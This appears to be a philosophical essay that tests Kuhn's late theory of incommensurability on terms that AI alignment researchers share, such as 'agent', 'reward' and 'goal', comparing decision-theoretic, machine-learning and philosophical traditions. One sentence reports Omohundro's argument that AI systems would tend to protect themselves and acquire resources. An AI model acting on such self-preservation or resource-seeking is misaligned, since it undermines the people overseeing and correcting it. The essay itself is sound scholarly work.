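# Do AI alignment researchers speak untranslatable languages? Kuhn's late theory tested on "agent", "reward", "goal", "optimizer" and "alignment"

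## Kuhn's late account of scientific vocabularies, and the three traditions compared

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science, best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He worked longest on the idea of incommensurability. In mathematics, two lengths are incommensurable if they have no common measure, like the side and the diagonal of a square. Kuhn first applied the term to theories on either side of a scientific revolution, and late in his life to specialties that exist side by side. He came to think that neighbouring specialists use vocabularies that nobody can fully translate into one another, even where the words look the same.

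AI alignment, roughly the field of getting AI systems to do what people want, looks like a natural place to test that claim. Its researchers came from decision theory, machine learning and philosophy. They share a small set of terms, including "agent", "reward", "goal", "optimizer" and "alignment", and have argued for years over what some of these mean. Most of these researchers do not mention Kuhn, so a finding of incommensurability would be an outsider's judgment. It would also have to meet the conditions of Kuhn's late theory, which is much narrower than the one that made him famous.

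### From paradigms to lexicons

In 1962 Kuhn's central notion was the paradigm. Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms* quotes his definition of paradigms as accepted examples of scientific work, including law, theory, application and instruments, on which later researchers model their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn argued that several things changed together when one paradigm replaced another: the field's problems and standards, its concepts, and, in a sense he never found easy to state, the world in which its scientists worked.

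Critics called the book's view relativist, because if two camps share neither concepts nor standards nor a world, it is hard to see how anyone could have a good reason to change sides. Some accused Kuhn of bringing "mob psychology" into science, as Elia recalls in *Thomas Kuhn*. Kuhn spent much of the next three decades denying that he had meant this and trying to state his view more exactly.

Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, returned to what he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had both claimed when they first used the term "incommensurable" in print twenty years earlier. They had claimed that the meanings of words such as "force" and "mass", or "element" and "compound", often changed with the theory, and that nobody could then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. This problem is local, affecting only some terms. Most keep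 their meanings when a theory changes, and scientists can use those to discuss their differences and compare the rival theories. McDowell, in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes Kuhn's statement that this local version was his original one, and accepts it. The philosopher Howard Sankey does not find it clearly stated in Kuhn's 1962 book. Which of them is right matters little for the late theory.

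Kuhn narrowed the claim again in "The Road Since Structure", his 1990 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association. He now thought that talk of language change in general was far too broad, so he confined himself to one class of words, kind terms, and the structure that holds them together. He called this structure a lexicon, meaning the structured vocabulary that a community must share before its members can describe their subject or argue about it. He worked out the consequences in "Afterwords" (1993), a reply to critics, and in a book he did not live to finish.

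That book, *The Plurality of Worlds*, appeared as a fragment in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). Mladenović reports in her *Editor's Introduction* that Kuhn had planned nine chapters, completed drafts of five and stopped partway through the sixth. He left only sparse notes for the part on meaning, truth and the world. The late theory therefore survives in lectures, essays and an unfinished book, and Kuhn had not settled one point that matters for a word like "reward".

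### Kinds that may not overlap

A kind term sorts things into a class and carries expectations about the members. Kuhn's rough grammatical test is that a kind term takes an indefinite article, alone or inside a suitable phrase. "A dog" passes, and so do terms for artefacts and social kinds. "An agent", "a reward", "a goal" and "an optimizer" also pass, but this shows little because most English nouns do.

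The demanding condition is the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds in one lexicon may share members only if one kind contains the other. Every dog can be a mammal because "mammal" contains "dog". But no dog is a cat, and no gold ring is a silver ring. Kuhn held that if people came upon a creature that was both dog and cat, they would have to redesign that part of their classification, not just add a word for the creature. Something like this happened with the platypus, which has fur and a bill, lays eggs and feeds its young on milk. European naturalists of the eighteenth century could not settle whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax.

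The principle that kinds don't overlap applies only to kinds that contrast with one another, as "dog" contrasts with "cat". "Dog" and "pet" don't contrast, so Rex can be both. The reason for the principle is that people who know what dogs and cats are expect different things of each. In "Afterwords", in a passage that McDowell quotes, Kuhn explained that a thing in the overlap of two contrasting kinds would be subject to two incompatible natural laws. Speakers would then be entitled to predict contradictory things about the same object.

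"Planet" is his best example. Ptolemaic astronomers counted seven planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which all wander against the fixed stars and, on Ptolemy's theory, circle the Earth. Copernicus and his followers counted six: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, all circling the Sun. The lists share five bodies, but only the first includes the Sun and the Moon and only the second includes the Earth, so neither class contains the other.

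A Ptolemaic astronomer who reads the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the sun" with his own lexicon will take it to mean that the Sun travels around itself, among other things, because he counts the Sun as a planet. He might try keeping his old word and adding a new one, "planet-C", for the Copernican class. But Mars would then be both a planet and a planet-C, so he would have to expect it to circle both the Earth and the Sun. On Kuhn's view, he therefore cannot just add to his lexicon and has to rebuild part of it. A critic may answer that he could use "planet-C" as a bare list of bodies, without any expectations about how they behave.

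Kuhn took a second example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French speakers divide floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others. No single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where the English one is. Kuhn did not spell out how the categories overlap, but a *tapis*, for example, may be what an English speaker calls a mat, a rug or a carpet. The failure of translation is modest, because some French sentence can correctly report any particular cat on any particular mat.

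Kuhn deliberately kept his claim modest. Lexicons can differ in many ways, but he called two lexicons incommensurable only if kinds in one cut across kinds in the other, a word is a kind term in one but not in the other, or their hierarchies clash in a way he said he had no room to explain. The lexicons match everywhere else, and those parts can be translated. He added that they must match a great deal, or a member of one community would have no bridgehead from which to learn the other's lexicon.

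Two people can define a word differently and still speak the same language. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn compared speakers to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinate grids. Each map gives Chicago different coordinates, but everyone finds the same city as long as the maps preserve relative distances. Similarly, two zoologists may recognize swans by different features, but they share a lexicon as long as they sort the birds alike. Collecting a dozen definitions of "agent" from alignment papers would therefore show nothing about incommensurability, because researchers who define the word differently may still pick out the same things and expect the same of them.

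Kuhn's account also suggests that changing the words may not resolve a dispute. Near the end of his sketch of kind terms in the 1990 address, he remarked that he might better speak of concepts than of words. He supposed that animals sort the world into kinds without naming them. A community could likewise stop using the word "planet" and still classify the objects in the sky exactly as before.

### Learning a language without translating it

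Kuhn concluded from his own experience as a historian that modern readers can understand Ptolemy even if some of his sentences have no equivalent in modern English. He had read passages in old scientific texts that seemed to be nonsense, and found that they made sense once he recovered what certain words had meant. The word translated as "motion" in Aristotle's physics covers every change that has two end points, so movement from one place to another is only one kind of "motion", alongside growth and changes of quality. Similarly, Max Planck's early papers on radiation look confused to a reader who takes his "energy element" to be an indivisible packet of energy. Kuhn argued that before 1907 Planck used the term for a mental division of a continuous range.

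In such a case the historian has learned a language, which is different from translating it. In Kuhn's strict sense, a translator replaces the words of one language with words of another that already existed, without changing what the words of the second language mean. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* calls the alternative "interpretation", and holds that interpreting an old theory in a later language is both possible and essential, while translating it is neither. The philosopher W. V. Quine had imagined a "radical translator" who arrives among an unknown people and compiles a manual for turning their sentences into English. Kuhn replied that Quine had misdescribed this man, who is learning the language and may succeed without being able to write the manual. In Kuhn's opinion, philosophers had mostly taken for granted the further claim that whatever one can learn one can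 also translate.

Someone who has learned both lexicons is bilingual and must always remember which community they are talking to, because communication is at risk when a speaker uses one lexicon and a listener interprets the sentence with the other. Mladenović makes a claim about practice that goes further than the 1990 address. On her reading, communities divided by incommensurable problems, lexicons and standards can understand each other's projects but cannot do science together. This prediction is testable, and a field whose papers have authors from two or three of the traditions would be evidence against it.

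The risk to communication goes deeper than ordinary ambiguity, because whether a statement can be true or false at all depends on the lexicon. Kuhn proposed evaluating a scientific statement in two steps. One first asks whether the statement is a candidate for being true or false. Accepting it as a candidate means accepting that nobody may assert both it and its contrary. Only then does one ask whether the evidence supports it, a question that the ordinary rules of evidence can answer once the lexicon is settled.

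Mladenović explains that in Aristotle's physics it is close to a matter of definition that there is no void, and no observation could count against it. A modern physicist who says there is no void is making a claim about vacuums, which pumps and gauges can help test. In "Afterwords" Kuhn went further and held that the Aristotelian propositions about the void, force and motion cannot be stated in a Newtonian vocabulary, even an enriched one. He accepted that this made him a relativist about what people can say, but denied that it made him one about truth.

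Kuhn added that even when a string of words is a candidate in both lexicons, the two communities use it to make different statements, and strong evidence for one statement need not be evidence for the other. This is the part of the theory that matters most for a live dispute, because two researchers could cite the same experiment for and against the same sentence, each reasoning correctly, and more experiments of that sort would not bring them together. The theory also suggests that a merely verbal quarrel would look rather similar to the people in it, so noticing that they talk past each other is not enough to tell which kind of dispute they are having.

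### Words that come with a law

A child learns "swan" by seeing swans next to ducks and geese and having someone correct the mistakes. "Planet" and "floor covering" are also learned by comparison with neighbouring kinds, but "force" is not. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes in unusual detail how students learn "force". Students learn the technical words of alignment research in much the same way.

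The physics student starts with words for bodies, places and times, and with enough mathematics to handle velocities and accelerations. The teacher then shows examples of forces, such as a straining muscle, a stretched spring and a heavy object. The student also has to give up some old intuitions. Children, like Aristotelians, think a falling stone or a spinning flywheel is moving freely, but for a Newtonian both motions are forced. Only motion in a straight line at constant speed is force-free. Because this can be shown directly only in interplanetary space, most students learn it from the description in Newton's first law, though Kuhn remembered a lecture demonstration with a block of ice sliding over a sheet of glass.

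Next they learn to measure force with a spring balance. That requires two more laws, Newton's third, on action and reaction, and Hooke's law, by which the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it. "Mass" then arrives together with the second law,

$$F = ma,$$

which serves as a statement about how bodies move and at the same time tells the student how to measure mass: apply a known force and see how much the body accelerates. After that the teacher can present the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. A different teacher could reverse the order, build the law of gravity into the introduction of "mass", and present the second law as the discovery. Students from the two classrooms would disagree about which law is true by definition. They would hardly notice until some stubborn anomaly forced one of the laws to go.

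Definition plays almost no part in this. The student learns the words and some physics together, and cannot later give up the law and keep the word. In "Afterwords" Kuhn therefore recognized two sorts of kind term. Most are normic, and people learn them in contrast sets, as they learn "liquid" along with "solid" and "gas". The others, including "force", are nomic, and people learn them together with related terms, from situations that exemplify laws of nature.

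By the time of the *Last Writings*, Kuhn had a new name, "singletons", for terms like "force" and "mass" that belong to no taxonomic tree and have no contrast set. He also thought that incommensurability between distant periods of a mature science occurs mainly in these terms. Newton's "mass", for example, does not mean the same thing as Einstein's. The place of singletons in his scheme is less clear. Mladenović introduces them among artefactual terms, as unobservable constructs that people learn within a practice, whereas Elia takes Kuhn to have classed them as neither purely natural nor artefactual. A more serious difficulty is whether the no-overlap principle applies to them. Kuhn sometimes said that it governs singletons as well as taxonomic kinds, but Mladenović reports passages in his notes where he seems to doubt that it covers all singletons. He was still working on the problem when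 he died.

This is awkward for alignment, since students meet "reward" and "utility" inside equations, which makes them look much more like "force" than like "dog". If the no-overlap principle did not apply to such words, Kuhn's sharpest test could not be used on the terms that cause most trouble. The best solution is probably to fall back on his reason for the principle. He ruled out overlap because it would put one thing under two incompatible laws, and that can happen as easily with terms learned from laws as with terms learned by contrast. One can then ask whether two communities, in using a word, commit themselves to law-like statements that cannot both hold of the same thing. This test is less precise than comparing two lists of planets, because one has to decide which of a community's statements belong to the meaning of the word and which are findings, and the example of the two classrooms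 suggests that the members themselves may not agree.

### New specialties as new species

The examples so far compare an old theory with its successor, or one natural language with another. Kuhn turned to specialties that exist at the same time only late in his work, and this changed his picture of how science develops. In his 1962 account, a revolution replaced one paradigm with another within a field. In the 1990 address he pointed out that after a revolution there are usually more fields than before. Sometimes a branch splits off from its parent, as sciences have repeatedly split off from philosophy and medicine. Sometimes a new field appears where two older ones seem to overlap, and people greet it as a reunification of the sciences. Physical chemistry and molecular biology began this way, but neither merged back into its parents. Such a field gradually gets its own journals and professional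 society, and often university chairs, laboratories and departments.

Kuhn came to see speciation as the biological counterpart of a scientific revolution, and said he had been wrong for many years to think of it as mutation. Historians can recognize a revolution, as biologists can a new species, only some time afterwards, and even then they cannot date it. Just as a species splits from a population whose members breed only with each other, a specialty splits from a community of specialists who talk mainly to each other. Biologists call whatever keeps two populations from interbreeding an isolating mechanism, and Kuhn gave the lexicon this role in science. It lets the members of a specialty communicate fully with each other but prevents them from communicating fully with anyone else. The differences between lexicons are local, "here and there" as he put it, but no common language can express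 the whole content of even two specialties.

People who value the unity of knowledge will find this depressing. Kuhn wrote that he had accepted it with much reluctance, but he thought it was good on balance. In his view, specialists, like craftsmen, get sharper tools by narrowing their range. Sciences with diverse lexicons can together solve puzzles about a wider range of phenomena than a single science with one lexicon could, and an energetic campaign for unity might slow the growth of knowledge. Marcum (2015), in *The evolving notion and role of Kuhn's incommensurability thesis*, describes this as a notion of progress in which science advances as specialties multiply and incommensurability keeps their lexicons separate.

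McDowell regards incommensurability and the formation of new lexicons through speciation as distinct phenomena, while Mladenović and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy read Kuhn as extending incommensurability to relations among living specialties. The wording of Kuhn's address favours the second reading, but the evidence he gave there for the extension is thin. His worked examples of untranslatable sentences concern French floor coverings and Ptolemaic planets. For physical chemistry and molecular biology, he described journals and departments but gave no sentence that a physical chemist can state and a physicist cannot. It is also unclear how much a difference in lexicon matters between specialists who study different things, since a geologist and a geneticist may have quite different vocabularies without ever contradicting each other.

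Alignment research is a better test on both counts. It formed where older fields meet, like the second sort of new specialty, and its researchers apply the same few words to the same machines.

### Three traditions

The three traditions are bodies of texts, examples and habits of argument, not groups of people. Many alignment researchers were trained in one tradition and write in another, and Kuhn would have called them bilinguals.

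The decision-theoretic tradition goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Its standard example is a choice between gambles. Suppose that Ann can have $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Write $U$ for her utility function, a numerical representation of her preferences over outcomes, and let it give 0 to nothing, 0.6 to $40 and 1 to $100. The expected utility of an option $a$ is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by its probability:

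$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

The coin toss comes to 0.5 and the certain $40 to 0.6, so Ann takes the $40. Decision theorists want to say what consistent choice requires of anyone or anything that chooses. That generality attracted people worried about machines much cleverer than their makers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued from such premises that very different AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later built an agenda called "agent foundations" around the theory of ideal reasoning. They like hard cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser faces someone who has already predicted the choice.

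For the machine-learning tradition the nearest thing to a founding text, as far as alignment is concerned, is Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Its readers learn the vocabulary from a loop. At each time step $t$ the learning system is in a state $s_t$, which describes its situation. It takes an action $a_t$. The environment then passes to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and supplies a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. The rule that maps situations to actions is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ when it gives a probability for each action, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

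$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

A textbook example is a robot on a grid of squares that gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a charger and 0 at every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run that reaches the charger on the third step has a return of 0.81, and a run that takes five steps has a return of about 0.66. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, typically by making the actions that preceded high returns more probable. With a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of a word. The reward often comes only at the end, when an automatic test or a second model scores the finished answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted such a second model to people's judgements about which of two short clips looked better, and used it to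 teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The practical aim throughout is a training procedure that reliably produces the behaviour its designers want.

Philosophers were writing about agents and goals long before the other two traditions were. The central texts here are Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) and Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Anscombe's example is a man working a pump. He is moving his arm, filling a cistern and, because the water contains poison, killing the people in the house. Which of these he does intentionally depends on what he knows and how he would answer if asked why. Philosophers in this tradition want to know what makes a movement an action, and what must be true of a thing for it to have intentions. Davidson's answer was that an action done for a reason is caused by a belief together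 with a desire or something like one. Dennett's requirements were weaker. If the best way to predict a chess computer is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, then on his view it has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that anyone needs. Other philosophers have disputed this ever since.

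## When different vocabularies are incommensurable and when they are only different

The three traditions teach their words with different examples and different laws, so their vocabularies differ, but this alone is little evidence that they are incommensurable. Some philosophers object that Kuhn's late theory confuses ordinary difference with incommensurability. Others doubt that incommensurability occurs at all, or that it does the harm Kuhn thought it did. These arguments provide most of what a usable test for incommensurability needs.

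### Do neighbouring specialties compete?

In *Conceptual Development in Interdisciplinary Research* (2012), the philosopher Hanne Andersen pointed out that the two sides in a scientific revolution try to explain the same things, and only one account survives. Specialties that exist side by side don't usually compete like this. If volcanologists and immunologists rarely talk to each other, the obvious explanation is that they have little to talk about, and we needn't assume that a barrier would stop them if they tried.

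Andersen thinks that when specialists do have something to talk about, their knowledge can interlock. She and Susann Wagenknecht used an example from the history of genetics. A cytologist knows that the chromosomes, the darkly staining bodies in the nuclei of cells, probably contain the hereditary material. A geneticist knows that offspring inherit traits in regular patterns and that something called a gene is responsible. A third scientist who learns both facts can conclude that the genes are on the chromosomes, without either specialist having to give anything up.

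Vincenzo Politi, in *Specialisation, Interdisciplinarity, and Incommensurability* (2017), agrees that vocabularies can differ without being incommensurable, but thinks that Andersen has looked only at specialties that have already divided up their subjects. His main example is virology, which K. Brad Wray had used to defend Kuhn in *Kuhn's Evolutionary Social Epistemology* (2011). In the late nineteenth century several researchers were looking for the cause of mosaic disease in tobacco and other plants, and Martinus Beijerinck concluded that it was not a bacterium. Many bacteriologists resisted, and for a long time they classed viruses as a special sort of bacteria. Their opponents disagreed among themselves about whether a virus was a liquid and whether it was alive. On Wray's account, bacteriologists could not fit viruses into their classification just by adding a new branch, so some of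 them split off and founded virology.

Today this case seems to support Andersen's view. Virologists study viruses, bacteriologists study bacteria, and nobody has to choose between the two fields. Politi, in *Scientific Revolutions, Specialization and the Discovery of the Structure of DNA* (2018), adds that the two groups can hardly attach different meanings to "virus", because the word has dropped out of bacteriology. That is a little too strong, since some viruses infect bacteria, but bacteriologists who discuss them use the word as virologists do. But while the dispute lasted, both camps were trying to explain the same diseased leaves, and they could not both be right. Politi concludes that incommensurability can drive two specialties apart even if it disappears once they have separated. It can also arise later, when established disciplines take up the same problem and model it in different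 ways.

Politi has shown that the camps competed, which Andersen's objection requires, but competition isn't enough for incommensurability either. Researchers on both sides could ask whether infected sap remained infectious after passing through a filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, and it did. If everyone understood that question the same way, at least this part of the dispute was an ordinary factual one.

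Politi's other example, "gene", has the opposite weakness. Classical geneticists identify a gene by its role in heredity, molecular biologists by its structure, and both uses survive. The two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, many Europeans can digest milk as adults, and they inherit this ability in the simple pattern that a classical geneticist expects of a single gene. But the difference in their DNA lies outside the stretch that codes for the milk-digesting enzyme, in the middle of what molecular biologists count as a neighbouring gene. Conversely, a molecular gene that is identical in every member of a population produces no pattern of inheritance for a classical geneticist to find. Politi calls the two conceptions semantically incommensurable. Yet a plant breeder and a molecular biologist can both know all of this and work together without contradicting each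 other. Andersen's description seems better here, because they count genes in two ways but don't hold rival theories.

McDowell holds that two vocabularies can be incommensurable only if they share a subject. There may be no common language for neuroscience and general relativity, but they have different subjects, so the question of translating one into the other hardly arises, and a scientist who takes up neuroscience gives up nothing in general relativity. A scientist who accepts modern chemistry, however, has to reject the older chemistry in which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Doing both chemistries at the same time would be incoherent, whereas doing neuroscience and relativity at the same time would only be very difficult. McDowell requires at least a threat of overlap, meaning that someone who tried to use both lexicons would apply them to the same things and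 form incompatible expectations. This is why he objects to Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen's reading of Kuhn, which he takes to make incommensurability the relation between specialties in general.

Alignment researchers often meet McDowell's condition because they discuss the same trained models. But someone who proves theorems about ideal choosers and someone who trains language models may use the same words while having less of a subject in common than it seems, so one has to check each word separately for a common subject.

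### Disagreements that survive perfect understanding

Kuhn described the barrier between specialties as linguistic, but Politi denies this. If specialists can always learn each other's language, as Kuhn insisted, it is unclear why language should keep them apart. Politi prefers Kuhn's broader 1962 notion of incommensurability, which included methods and standards as well as meanings. Kuhn thought that scientists agree on what makes a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But even scientists who understand each other perfectly may disagree about how much each of these should count, so that one group prefers the more accurate theory and another the more promising one.

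Politi finds evidence of incommensurability in a five-year ethnographic study by Nancy Nersessian's team of two systems biology laboratories. Many modellers in this field had trained as engineers and were used to precise systems, so they had to change their standards when they began working with living cells, which are messier. The interpretation is Politi's own, as Nersessian's team did not speak of incommensurability.

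Politi wrote *Incommensurability, plain difference and communication in interdisciplinary research* (2019) for a wider audience. When a reader asked him to define his terms, he answered that some failures of communication come from vagueness and ambiguity, and that a little clarification fixes these. Where there is incommensurability, he said, people will still disagree about fundamentals however much they clarify. For example, one side will see no point in running an experiment at all, so the dispute won't be about whether to run it *n* or *n* + 1 times.

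The methodological disagreement Politi describes is real, and anyone who has watched alignment researchers argue about which experiments are worth doing will recognize it. But it doesn't support Kuhn's late theory, which is about failures of translation. Two groups who understand each other completely and still want different experiments have translated successfully, so if anything they are evidence against the theory. Politi admits that the narrow, semantic version is more precise, but replies that it misses some of the main problems of scientific practice. He may well be right, in which case methodological disagreement should be judged separately.

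Harel (2026), in *Productivity of interdisciplinary research as a challenge to Kuhn's account of incommensurability*, goes further and uses the success of joint research to argue against Kuhn. If different scientific traditions were incommensurable, he argues, interdisciplinary research would be extremely unproductive. Because it isn't, he concludes that they are not incommensurable. His target is the thesis of Kuhn's 1962 book, which he states as a claim about every pair of scientific traditions. A few productive partnerships would be enough to refute a claim that broad.

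The late theory is harder to refute in this way. It allows that people can learn both lexicons, and it limits incommensurability to some words, so two disciplines might do excellent work together even if neither could translate a few of the other's terms. Joint papers by decision theorists and machine-learning researchers would count against Mladenović's stronger claim, but they would not show that everyone who wrote them means the same thing by "agent".

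### Different meanings or different beliefs

Donald Davidson attacked the idea of rival conceptual schemes in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He first considered a total failure of translation. If we could not translate anything a group of creatures uttered, he argued, we would have no reason to think they had a language, and so no reason to think they had concepts different from ours.

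Kuhn's late theory concerns only partial failures of translation, and for these Davidson had a different argument. An interpreter has to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and can only begin by assuming that they are right about most things. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The interpreter chooses whichever reading makes better sense of everything else the friend says and does. Davidson thought nothing further could settle whether the friend had different concepts or only different opinions.

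Davidson also remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at using the language that came after a revolution to describe the time before it. Dudley Shapere and Israel Scheffler had similarly complained in the 1960s that Kuhn claimed the old theories were incommensurable with modern language and then explained them in modern language. According to Politi, Kuhn replied that incommensurability is local and that people can learn to interpret what they cannot translate. That reply seems enough to clear Kuhn of refuting himself.

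The problem of the yawl is more serious when diagnosing incommensurability in an active field. Two researchers who disagree about whether a language model "has goals" may have different lexicons, or they may share one and disagree about language models. A single sentence isn't enough to tell which, and the best evidence is how they use "goal" across many cases. A friend who calls every ketch a yawl, and can say correctly where the masts are, uses the word differently, while one who does it once, in fog, has made a mistake.

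### Different words for the same things

A further objection concerns reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out. In *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* (2018), Howard Sankey argued that terms with different meanings in two theories may still pick out some or all of the same things. The theories' claims can then agree or conflict, and scientists can compare them.

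McDowell answers with two of Kuhn's examples. Gold has been classed as a metal through every change of chemical theory, and much the same samples have counted as gold, so "gold" roughly fits Sankey's account. "Water" does not fit, because the class it named changed. In 1750 chemists regarded water as an elementary body that was essentially liquid. After the chemical revolution of the 1780s, the same chemical substance could also be solid or gaseous, so the class now included ice and steam, and the neighbouring classes had changed too. A historian can still work out what an eighteenth-century chemist was referring to on a particular occasion, but Kuhn considered this only a preliminary to interpretation. Modern chemists who tried to add "phlogiston" to their vocabulary would have to change what they mean by "element" and much else.

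McDowell and Sankey seem to be right about different things. McDowell shows that overlapping reference doesn't make two classifications translatable. But Sankey's objection requires only that theories can be compared, and a jar of water is enough for that. If one chemist says the liquid is an element and another says it is a compound, they can try to take it apart to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Kuhn did not consider incommensurable theories incomparable, though he did deny that scientists can compare them directly, one belief at a time, with the same observations. This denial looks too strong where both sides can point at the same object. Alignment researchers can very often point at the same model, training run and transcript, so Sankey's objection is stronger in their field than in the history of physics. Kuhn's best reply concerns words like "force",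 for which there is no individual thing to point at.

Even where classes cut across each other, the result may be harmless. Politi cites two works that raise problems for the hierarchies in Kuhn's theory. Jeffrey McDonough's *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* (2003) bears on the periodic table, which is not a hierarchy because its rows and columns overlap without one containing the other. Carbon, for example, shares a column with silicon and a row with nitrogen. Stéphanie Ruphy's *Are Stellar Kinds Natural Kinds?* (2010) deals with stars, which astronomers classify in several overlapping ways. Betelgeuse and Proxima Centauri belong to the same class by surface temperature, but by brightness Betelgeuse is a supergiant and Proxima Centauri is a dwarf.

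Astronomers are not confused by this, because a star's temperature class and its brightness class lead them to expect different but compatible things. Kuhn could say that his ban on overlap applies only to kinds that contrast, and that "cool star" does not contrast with "supergiant". This reply is fair, but it means that finding two overlapping classes in alignment research is not enough to show incommensurability. A critic must also show that people who use the two classes expect incompatible things of the members the classes share.

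### Banning the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) proposes a practical way to find out whether people are arguing about anything except a word. It discusses an example from William James in which a squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves too and always keeps the trunk between them. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel, because some use "go round" to mean passing to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, while others use it to mean passing in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side.

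Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed expression and ask whether the parties still disagree about anything in the original dispute. If James's friends may not say "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, so their dispute was verbal. The test gives a similar result for the dispute about whether Pluto is a planet. Without the word "planet", astronomers agree about Pluto's size, orbit and neighbours. They may still disagree about which classification is most useful, which is a real question, but measuring Pluto can't settle it.

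The test has two weaknesses. First, some words may be so basic that banning them hides a real disagreement. Chalmers allowed for such "bedrock" disputes, and "ought" is a plausible case, since two people who disagree about what someone ought to do may have no simpler words for their disagreement. Second, if people learn words in groups, as Kuhn's theory holds, the parties can obey a ban on one word and continue the same dispute using related ones. Banning "planet" achieves little if everyone says "wanderer" instead and means what they meant before. The parties therefore have to give up the near-synonyms too, and describe what they expect to observe.

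Chalmers also considered letting both sides keep the word, with a subscript to show which sense they mean. This is a separate test, and it matters more for Kuhn's theory. When two senses are only different, a speaker can add both to the same vocabulary and lose nothing. Kuhn claimed that speakers can't do this for some pairs of terms.

### Four questions and five verdicts

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any word that two traditions share.

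1. Are both uses kind terms whose members overlap without one class containing the other?
2. Do the traditions compete over the same phenomena?
3. Does a new word or a subscript remove the conflict without changing other terms?
4. What disagreement is left when the word is banned?

The first question comes from Kuhn's no-overlap principle. It is somewhat stricter than his own definition, which also counted cases where a word is a kind term in only one of the lexicons. For words that students learn from equations, such as "reward", a test for incompatible law-like statements replaces the comparison of lists. The second question restates Andersen's objection as a condition, and McDowell requires much the same. The third tests Kuhn's claim that some terms can't simply be added to a lexicon, and the fourth comes from Chalmers.

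| Verdict | Answers that lead to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated uses | The classes share no members and the senses have no connection | "Mole" in zoology and in chemistry |
| Polysemy | The senses are related, a subscript removes the conflict, and no disagreement is left | "Newspaper" for the printed copy and for the company |
| Different subjects | The classes may overlap, but the two communities make no rival claims about the members | "Gene" for a plant breeder and for a molecular biologist |
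| Factual or methodological disagreement | The communities compete, a subscript does no harm, and something is still in dispute without the word | Whether a bacterium causes mosaic disease |
| Taxonomic incommensurability | Yes to questions 1 and 2, no to question 3 | "Planet" for Ptolemy and for Copernicus |

More than one verdict can apply to the same word. For example, a word may be polysemous, with two related senses, and the people who use those senses may also disagree about a matter of fact. The fourth question shows how much taxonomic incommensurability matters, not whether it exists, because much of the original dispute may not depend on the word.

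None of the works discussed here applies Kuhn's late theory to AI alignment. This report does, and its verdicts rest only on the arguments given for them. Readers will disagree most about the third question, as Kuhn's best example shows.

### "Planet" as a worked example

Both questions are easy to answer for "planet". On the first, the Ptolemaic and Copernican lists of planets overlap, and neither contains the other. On the second, both groups of astronomers wanted to explain and predict the paths of the same lights across the sky, and they gave incompatible accounts of which bodies circle which.

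The third question is harder to answer. A Ptolemaic astronomer could keep "planet" and treat "planet-C" as a bare list of the six Copernican bodies without contradicting himself, but he would not have acquired the Copernican word. When William Herschel found a new object in 1781, now called Uranus, astronomers worked out that it followed a nearly circular path round the Sun, beyond Saturn, and so they counted it as a planet. A list of six names would have given them no reason to do that. To use "planet-C" as the Copernicans used "planet", the Ptolemaic astronomer has to expect its members to circle the Sun, which brings back the contradiction about Mars.

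A Copernican who wants to keep the older word seems to have an easier time. He can define a "wanderer" as a body that people on Earth see moving against the fixed stars, and say there are seven wanderers visible to the naked eye and six planets. McDowell accepts that a modern speaker can form a term that covers exactly the bodies the Greeks called planets, but he denies that anyone can consistently use it along with the system it came from, in which the planets circle the Earth. So the answer to the third question depends on whether "circles the Earth" was part of the old word's meaning or only a belief about wanderers, which is Davidson's problem again, this time in Kuhn's favourite case.

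A decent argument supports Kuhn. If "planet" had simply meant "wanderer", no discovery could have made the Earth a planet, because nobody on Earth sees it move against the stars. The Copernicans had to redraw the class, and the neighbouring words changed with it. In Politi's reconstruction, the Sun becomes a star, the Moon goes into a new class of satellites, and the Earth, which had not been a celestial body, becomes one. The answer to the third question is therefore probably no, which would make "planet" a case of taxonomic incommensurability, though a less clear one than Kuhn's account suggests.

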